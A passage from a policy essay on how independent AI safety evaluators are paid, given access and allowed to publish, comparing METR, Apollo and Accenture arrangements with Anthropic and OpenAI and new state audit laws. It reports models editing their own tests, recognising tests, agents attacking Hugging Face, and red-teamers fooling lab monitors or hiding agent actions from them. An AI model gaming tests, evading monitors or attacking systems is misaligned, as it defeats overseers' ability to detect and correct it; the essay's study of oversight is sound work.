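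The missing reasoning matters because the estimates were very uncertain. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed to some extent and that the redactions prevented them from giving more detailed estimates. Without the evidence, an outside expert can't easily judge which researchers are right.

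Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

If Cotra is right, redactions do more damage in METR's evaluation than in an ordinary audit. Because a financial auditor applies published rules, a reader can accept the verdict without seeing the invoices. METR was still partly working out how to answer its question, and other researchers would normally help by looking for mistakes. If some details are too sensitive to publish, a compromise would be to show a second evaluator the full evidence, though that evaluator would also need Anthropic's permission.

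### Testing without permission

An evaluator can escape much of this pressure by testing models that anyone can download. METR published evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June, without company involvement. METR could run the models on hardware of its choice and publish without anyone's permission. DeepSeek could not take back a model that METR had already downloaded, so *p* in the inequality was close to zero.

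Because METR worked without company involvement, it could not start until the models were public. Its R1 evaluation appeared about six weeks after DeepSeek released the model. METR also had no inside information about how DeepSeek had trained R1, what unreleased models the company was using, or whether the company's own agents had misbehaved. METR's list includes no evaluations without company involvement after June 2025.

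Outsiders can't download most of the leading American models, so they must query the public versions. The table compares the three positions.

| | Downloadable model, no permission | Private model, public access only | Private model, by invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can test | The released model, including its internals | The released model's answers | Unreleased models, with whatever tools the lab allows |
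| What it learns about training and internal use | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes | Whatever the lab agrees to share |
| Who controls publication | The evaluator | The evaluator, within the terms of service | Depends on the agreement |
| What the developer can take away | Later models, by not releasing them | The evaluator's account | The next model, internal data and interviews |

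An outsider without permission can measure many capabilities of public models, but could not have produced METR's Frontier Risk Report. To judge whether companies could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning, METR needed to know whether the agent could do hard thinking without writing it down. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through a long series of steps without writing them out. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the written reasoning to look legible. METR had to rely on the companies for both the architectural information and the statement about training.

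METR's researcher inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that a current model would find the same attack very hard. An outsider could not have learned either of these things by querying Claude.

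Outsiders who see only public models can even get the overall trend wrong. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic came partly from three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026 (The Indian Express). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and a test of the released version comes too late for that danger.

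### Why queries are not enough

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues set out the general argument in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access only lets an auditor send a model inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. The paper adds a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

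Suppose an auditor wants to find prompts that make a model give dangerous instructions. With queries alone, the auditor can only try prompts, and a thousand refusals are little evidence about the prompts that nobody tried. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a dangerous answer, and use this to search much more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out an ability that it normally hides or refuses to use.

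An auditor who relies on queries can also mistake the cause of a good result. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and the filter might not protect a copy of the model that the lab uses internally. A model's explanation of its answer may be wrong. Anthropic needed internal access to find that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

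Labs can reasonably object that deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal a model or copy the methods behind it. Casper and colleagues reply that a lab can let auditors run tests that need this access through a special interface or at a secure site, without handing over the weights. That seems to answer much of the security objection, though auditors still can't reliably determine a model's intentions with white-box tools.

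But their proposal makes the problem of control harder. An evaluator with a special interface, internal documents and a desk at the lab can find out much more than one with an ordinary account, but it also has more to lose. In the inequality, deeper access raises *V*. It may also raise *q* if it lets several evaluators check the same finding, but not if the lab admits only one.

### Protecting uninvited evaluators

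A company has a cruder form of control over people who test its private models without an invitation, because it can close their accounts or threaten legal action if they break its terms of service. Those terms may forbid asking a model to help with a crime, which a researcher has to do to find out whether it will. Some researchers may avoid the work because they fear these consequences.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI companies protect researchers through two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for this testing. Some software companies give security researchers similar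 protection.

Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult, since a criminal could also claim to be doing research. If the company decides, it can still exclude its critics. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could therefore vouch for researchers, and people whose accounts are suspended would have a fair way to appeal. This would lower *p* for a researcher with an ordinary account, with fairly little burden on the labs.

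A safe harbour would let people who have no obligations to the lab check at least part of what an invited evaluator says. It can't replace the access that METR had, because it would not show anyone a lab's internal models, incident records or monitoring systems. The labs' most prominent moves since then have been agreements that give a few chosen evaluators much deeper access, which do little for researchers no lab has invited.

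## Does placing evaluators inside the labs make them more independent?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let a few outside evaluators start working inside the company. An evaluator inside a lab can look for evidence itself instead of relying on what the lab selects, which makes it more independent in one important way. But it also has more to lose if the lab doesn't invite it back. Whether it is more independent overall seems to depend mostly on the terms it gets, which differ a good deal between the two labs.

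### Why evaluators wanted to get inside

Outside tests usually start when a lab has nearly finished a model. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and it wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments". They would study copies of the model saved at different points in its later training, along with records of what the model did, the tasks it practised on and the reward signals it received. They would also look at how the developer responded to warning signs.

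Suppose that halfway through training, a model often edits its own tests in order to pass them. The developer notices and penalises this. By the end, the model has either stopped or learned to do it only where nobody will notice. An evaluator who receives only the finished model may see no edited tests in either case. One who also has the training records knows about the problem, and can compare saved copies of the model to find out when the edits stopped appearing and what the developer had just changed. The evaluator may still be unable to tell which explanation is right, but will know what to investigate.

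Tests of a finished model also miss much of what happens when a lab uses AI internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so an evaluator who wants more access has to negotiate for it.

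METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They used OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises, and someone accompanied them on site. Among other things, they found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. They could hardly have learned this by querying a public model.

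The publication terms were much less generous. OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

### Three different promises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company that day. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

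Later that month both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and several technology companies. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes evaluators working inside the company or having an employee's access.

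So a lab could probably comply with the accord by hiring an auditor to review documents off-site, which would be much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's essay. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages $200 million a year each, nearly 15 times what METR received in contributions in 2024. The figure isn't a fee, because building capacity could include recruitment and training as well as inspections.

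Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. In March 2026, Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. It also expected its business with its main AI partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, to more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

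In the inequality for a paid inspector, *R* therefore includes all of Accenture's business with Anthropic, and Anthropic wouldn't need to threaten to withdraw it. Accenture helps its own clients use Claude, so a report that Claude was dangerous could cost Accenture sales whether or not Anthropic objected. This is arguably worse than Arthur Andersen's position at Enron, since Andersen's business didn't depend on helping other clients use Enron's products.

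Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and it knows a lot about how businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not. The deal also isn't exclusive, and Accenture will work with other developers in a similar way, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. These are good reasons to have Accenture test safeguards for business customers, but much weaker reasons to rely on its judgment about whether Anthropic should train a more dangerous model.

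Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, Accenture didn't seem to have that access yet. A Reuters story published by NDTV reported that all of Anthropic's evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The highest tier adds access like an employee's, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it.

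METR's team of six can use internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the company's post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

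The exception for architecture could matter a lot. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR used architectural information from the companies to judge whether their models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If Anthropic changed its architecture in a way that made this possible, METR's team might have to rely on someone at Anthropic to tell them.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information, but only in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are much better than those of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve.

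METR also planned to use its own money for this work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is rather flattering, because a bank examiner works for the regulator, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't replace the examiner. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably choose a different evaluator next time.

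### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. What they can see depends on what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs. It includes "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement, which ITPro quotes. Each organisation has its own subject:

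- Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed provisionally to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss.
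- Goodfire is analysing the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations (NDTV), but it isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and Apollo usually charges a fee, so it would be normal for OpenAI to pay Apollo. Transluce is a nonprofit that raises donations, but it could still charge for its work. Goodfire is a company, and OpenAI's own researchers will use its work, so it would be slightly odd if it were unpaid.

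Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders care about more than pleasing OpenAI. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's shareholders would presumably want to hear it.

### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

Apollo's pilot is the most detailed of the four in public. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, in two stages:

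1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Models do not attempt subversion even in strong tests and under deliberate attack.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

The claims work well together because the evidence for one can cover a weakness in another. A clean result on the second claim could mean that the model recognised the tests. The third claim concerns real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but OpenAI may not have noticed every attempt. The fourth claim matters a lot because a lack of recorded attempts would show very little if OpenAI couldn't detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence about training doesn't depend on catching a finished model misbehaving.

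Apollo can't prove the third claim. Suppose it reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and finds no attempts. If it would have recognised any attempt, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if OpenAI's agents ran a million sessions in that period, there could still have been up to 300 attempts. An honest report would probably have to give an upper limit on the rate of subversion rather than say there had been none.

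For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints (including unreleased ones), relevant training data, records of interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Apollo also gets computing power and access to researchers who can explain the context. This covers most of what Apollo asked for in its proposal for training-run assessments. But "selected" and "relevant" leave plenty of room for disagreement, and by December Apollo's head of research had publicly complained that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised, which OpenAI disputed.

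Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover incentives in training, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. That condition is hard to enforce because almost any serious finding about how OpenAI trains its models will rest on something confidential. OpenAI will usually have an acceptable reason for a redaction, even if its real reason is to avoid embarrassment. Apollo is better protected by its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

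A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI mentions that one training task had been rewarding models for hiding their mistakes, and that the team quietly replaced it. If Apollo can find the old task or a record of the change, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise it needs an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the researcher said.

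OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story. California also sued OpenAI in November over incidents that the state says showed a loss of control, so the company's lawyers will care about informal remarks that end up in print. But some of the most useful things employees can tell an outsider were never written down.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. A worried employee would therefore have to accept that the company would know about the conversation beforehand. This is probably the worst of the terms, because it is the most likely to deter the people with the most to say. Anthropic's employees can speak to METR's team much more freely.

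Apollo Research's principles are compatible with most of this. It tries to keep sensitive information to as few people as is practical, so it could hardly object to every limit on access. Its rule against accepting work that would misrepresent its results is harder to satisfy here. If Apollo heard something alarming that it could neither verify nor publish, every sentence in its report could be accurate and the report could still convey less alarm than the team felt. To prevent that, Apollo would have to use its right to describe what was missing, and do so forcefully.

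The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic, for now | METR, from donations | Not confirmed |
| Access | Promised as comparable to an employee's, but more limited than METR's in October | On a par with Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models and records, and employees OpenAI has approved |
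| Duration | Both companies plan to invest over five years | Not confirmed | Four months |
| Right to publish | More limited than METR's in October | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, two reports |
| What the lab can redact | Not confirmed | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Right to say what is missing | Not confirmed | Can describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Can explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

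### What evaluators said they needed

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, an industry group called AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions that embedding should meet, and more than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The first is that evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The letter rules out ownership or governance by a lab, "other significant commercial business" with one, and payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't rule out other fees. Accenture plainly fails this test. METR seems to pass it at both labs, though it's unclear how far redactions reduce its editorial control. Apollo could pass while charging OpenAI, provided it doesn't also sell OpenAI much software.

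OpenAI does better on the second condition, which is to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. It signed up four at once, while Anthropic had given its highest level of access only to METR. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

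The third condition is openness about methods, access and terms. It includes prompt communication with a company's board and a time limit on redacting a report. Neither Reuters' account of METR's terms nor Apollo's summary of its own mentions such a limit. Without one, a lab with no veto could still delay an awkward report for months by arguing over redactions.

Fourth, the letter asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR's donors already provide that kind of funding. An evaluator that relies on fees from the lab it works in would have to arrange such funding separately.

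The last condition is that evaluators have access equivalent to that of a lab's highly privileged employees and can talk candidly one-on-one with relevant staff. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI don't, mainly because they restrict conversations with employees.

Some of the signatories have an interest in these conditions. They include the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI and a member of METR's policy staff, although they all signed in a personal capacity. The letter places more demands on the labs than on the evaluators. For example, none of the five conditions requires an evaluator to show that it can keep a lab's secrets. Reuters has reported that the labs worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR now has people working with two competitors.

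The letter also mentions AEF-1, an earlier standard that defines terms for credible evaluations, and cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of it. METR made substantial concessions in that project, including letting companies withdraw without public notice. So adopting the standard evidently didn't take away most of the companies' bargaining power.

The evaluators also haven't insisted on their own minimum terms. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in September, and in November Transluce accepted an agreement with OpenAI that critics consider far too narrow. Its decision is understandable, since refusing might have meant learning nothing, but the labs have probably noticed that evaluators accept less than they ask for.

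### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. A year earlier, OpenAI had given protection against blind spots as a reason for using outside assessors.

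Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he doesn't think they meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks it plausible that they satisfy the accord, so the omission looks like a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one. He still hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

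OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally (Boise State Public Radio). Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

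The critics seem right about the promise. An employee can ask a colleague what a message means, but Apollo's team can do so only if the colleague is on a list. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference very well, because Anthropic had no standard to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. A better excuse is that OpenAI was admitting four organisations at once, which creates more opportunities for leaks. That excuse will look much weaker if the second phase has the same restrictions.

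OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they were worried the company was going back on its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators after the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the four agreements, he wrote that Altman's phrase about access had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

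Boise State Public Radio reports the former employees' view of the embedding programme but does not give OpenAI's reason for dismissing them. OpenAI's statement in the story is about the assessors' access. There is therefore little basis for concluding that OpenAI dismissed the employees for supporting outside evaluation. Korbak's role in the investigation is only weak evidence that it did.

The dismissals could still make an embedded evaluator's job harder, whatever the reason for them. Evaluators need employees who know where the problems are and will talk about them, and employees who suspect that talking is risky may keep quiet. In its letter, the Forum asks labs not to retaliate against evaluators, but none of the letter's five conditions protects the employees who help them.

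### Closer to the evidence, and to the company

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is probably the best evidence of what an outsider can learn from this kind of access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the study began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it (ETV Bharat). But METR saw internal data and interviewed staff for 11 weeks, much as an embedded team would.

Some of what it learned came from informal Slack polls and conversations. The Indian Express reported that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR's own trial with programmers is a reason not to take such numbers literally, but the increase is still informative. An evaluator at OpenAI without access to Slack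 would find it harder to collect such evidence.

The study also seems to have changed the minds of METR's team, who, Mowshowitz writes, had not expected AI to be substantially accelerating Anthropic's progress. They came out more worried than they went in, which would be surprising if they had grown too sympathetic to Anthropic. But this is a fairly easy test of their independence, because Anthropic had already said that AI was speeding up its research, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. It would be a harder test if METR found something that Anthropic denied.

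Not everything METR learned reached the public. In its summary of the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Embedding may often mean that the public has to take the evaluator's word, instead of the lab's, for how safe the lab is. Independence therefore matters more for an embedded evaluator than for an outsider who publishes all the evidence.

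An embedded evaluator has more access to lose, so *V* in the earlier inequality goes up. Embedding may also raise *q*, the chance of exposure, because some employees will know what the evaluator saw and will notice if the report leaves it out. But this helps only if those employees feel able to speak up, and many of them own shares in the company.

Evaluators who share an office with lab staff can also find it awkward to criticise them, even when no contract is at stake. Italy's lottery for town auditors may have worked partly because it replaced auditors who lived in the towns they audited. Apollo's four-month pilot gives its staff less time to grow attached to OpenAI, but OpenAI plans further embedded assessments, so Apollo may be finishing its reports just as OpenAI decides whom to invite next. A multi-year contract that the lab couldn't end early would remove most of the pressure to please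 the lab, and the evaluator could rotate its staff so that none of them stayed long enough to grow attached.

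## Could governments, levies or pooled funds pay instead?

Under every arrangement so far, someone with an interest in the findings can end the work. A lab can stop paying Apollo or stop inviting METR, and METR's donors can stop giving. Public or pooled money might avoid this, but that also depends on who picks the evaluator, who decides what it examines and who can stop the work. The audit laws that American states passed in 2026 mostly let a lab keep choosing and paying its own auditor.

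### Public institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart run on public money, and their own staff do much of the testing. Labs pay them no fees, so a lab can't threaten to take its business elsewhere.

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The sums cover different periods, but the gap is large, and the British institute has had enough money to help fund METR as well as run its own tests.

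Neither institute can insist on seeing an unreleased model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institutes therefore face the same pressure over access as METR. Public money also cannot give them more time for testing. The British institute spent only three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage, presumably because Anthropic was about to release the model, not because the institute lacked funds.

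Unlike a nonprofit, a government can change the law if a lab refuses to be evaluated. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing programme inside the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them before putting them on the market. Labs could no longer refuse, but one government would both pay for the tests and run them. If it were also the only body with access, nobody else could check its results.

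Public institutes are also exposed to politics. Britain's was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later and was renamed again in 2026. Both have kept testing for dangerous abilities, so the new names are weak evidence that the tests have become softer. But a minister who wants labs to invest in the country has some reason to prefer findings that attract little attention. Without changing any reports, the minister can encourage such findings by cutting the institute's budget or moving its staff to other work.

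### Public contracts with private evaluators

Governments can also hire an evaluator, as the European AI Office has done with METR. The UK institute hired Apollo during Apollo's first year to build tests of models' ability to deceive.

A contract like this gives an evaluator income that no lab can withdraw, but Apollo still relied on other funders. By May 2024, it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and had two commercial contracts (Apollo Research, 2024). It was also advising one lab on the part of the lab's safety policy that dealt with deception. Apollo had already lost staff for lack of money. Some took jobs in industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries they expected.

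Both contracts paid for methods and advice. As METR and Apollo describe them, neither paid for an inspection of a particular lab's unreleased model, which would still have required the lab's permission. This makes public contracts a good way to pay for shared tests. They are less suited to work that changes direction halfway through, because an official who orders a deception test, for example, usually has to describe it before anyone knows whether it will work.

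### Industry money at one remove

Labs can pay into a fund that someone else manages. The best-known example is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists together contributed more than $10 million. The fund was meant to support independent researchers, mainly in developing new evaluations and ways of attacking models to find their flaws. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies.

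Pooling makes researchers' funding less dependent on what they find. If four companies contribute equally and one leaves over a finding, the fund loses a quarter of its income, and a manager who isn't beholden to that company can keep supporting the researcher. But the companies decide whether to contribute again, so they can still let the whole fund run down. The amount pooled was also small, less than METR alone received in contributions in 2024.

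The separation between the companies and the grants weakened in 2025, when Meridian closed and the Forum took over running the fund itself. This matters even if nobody planned it, because the industry's own body now manages grants to people who may criticise the industry. A fund meant to last would need a rule about who takes over if its manager closes.

Anthropic's programme of July 2024 was much less independent of its funder. Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose new evaluations that it might fund, giving priority to tests relevant to its AI Safety Levels, other measures of advanced capabilities and safety, and tools for building evaluations. It did not name a total budget, and it reviewed the proposals itself, so the same company supplied the money, chose the recipients and set the subjects. This is a sensible way for a lab to buy tests it wants to use, but a researcher who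 wanted to investigate Anthropic's own conduct would have needed another funder. By September 2026, Anthropic said that pooled or government sources should fund evaluators in the long term.

### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

The law can ensure that somebody pays. The table compares the provisions on auditors in four texts: the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); two Californian laws, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026); and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

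| Text | Must a lab hire an auditor? | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What does independence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The lab | The lab | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on results |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever wants an assessment | The assessed company may, at reasonable market rates | Pay doesn't depend on results, and the assessed company doesn't control or manage the verifier |
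| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No rule | The client may, if the pay is reasonable | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, every year | The lab | The lab | As in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes, for the largest labs | The lab, from a list of licensed organisations | No rule, but presumably the lab | Independence from the AI industry, under rules that a federal official would write |

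None of them takes the choice away from the company. In Gujarat, that choice was one of the main things the reformers changed.

### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The earlier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

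From 2028, the requirement prevents a lab that dislikes a report from simply stopping its audits. That could lower *p*, the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report, in the inequality for a paid inspector, *pR* > *qL*. But the lab can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year, so *p* falls only if such auditors are hard to find. The law also doesn't define a "financial interest". If the phrase covers only shares and similar stakes, Accenture could audit Anthropic while helping its own clients use Claude, but a broader reading might disqualify it.

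The auditor's main job is to say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own published safety framework. This resembles a SOC 2 report. An auditor could find that a lab had complied even if its framework was inadequate, and wouldn't have to test any models.

The best part of the law is the access it gives the auditor. The auditor has a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The lab may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking, but it can't refuse to show them. METR has never had a legal right like this.

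The public gets only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the lab must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The lab must also describe and justify the redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the lab must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

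### California and the EU

California's governor signed both state laws on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as a voluntary framework. A state agency has until 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", which will then have to report any relevant changes in their funding sources each year. A lab may want an assessment even if none is required, because if someone sues over harm from its AI, a court can take into account that an audit was done to a recognised standard. The lab might want a thorough auditor, who would be more likely to persuade a judge, or just the cheapest one who qualifies.

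AB 1405 has more useful rules about conflicts of interest. Its ban on auditing one's own work would probably stop Apollo from auditing a lab's monitoring if Apollo had sold Watcher to that lab. But the law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test for scheming might fall outside it. Accounting firms can follow their own professional standards on independence instead of these rules.

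The legislature also weakened the bill's rule against auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version would have barred this for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Koivula and Tlaie had listed the hope of a future job with a client among the risks to an evaluator's judgment. The final rule does little to reduce that risk, because an auditor can easily wait a few weeks until the audit ends. The law does bar a lab's former employees from working on an audit for 12 months if they had a material role in what it examines.

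These laws may matter more as preparation for future audit requirements. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws start building the infrastructure for such requirements.

The EU has gone a little further than California, though through a code that companies choose to sign. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI notes that the code requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The lab appoints the evaluator. It can go without one if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could be important because there are so few evaluators, and a lab that offered poor terms might find none and then rely on its own tests.

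### The FRONTIER Act

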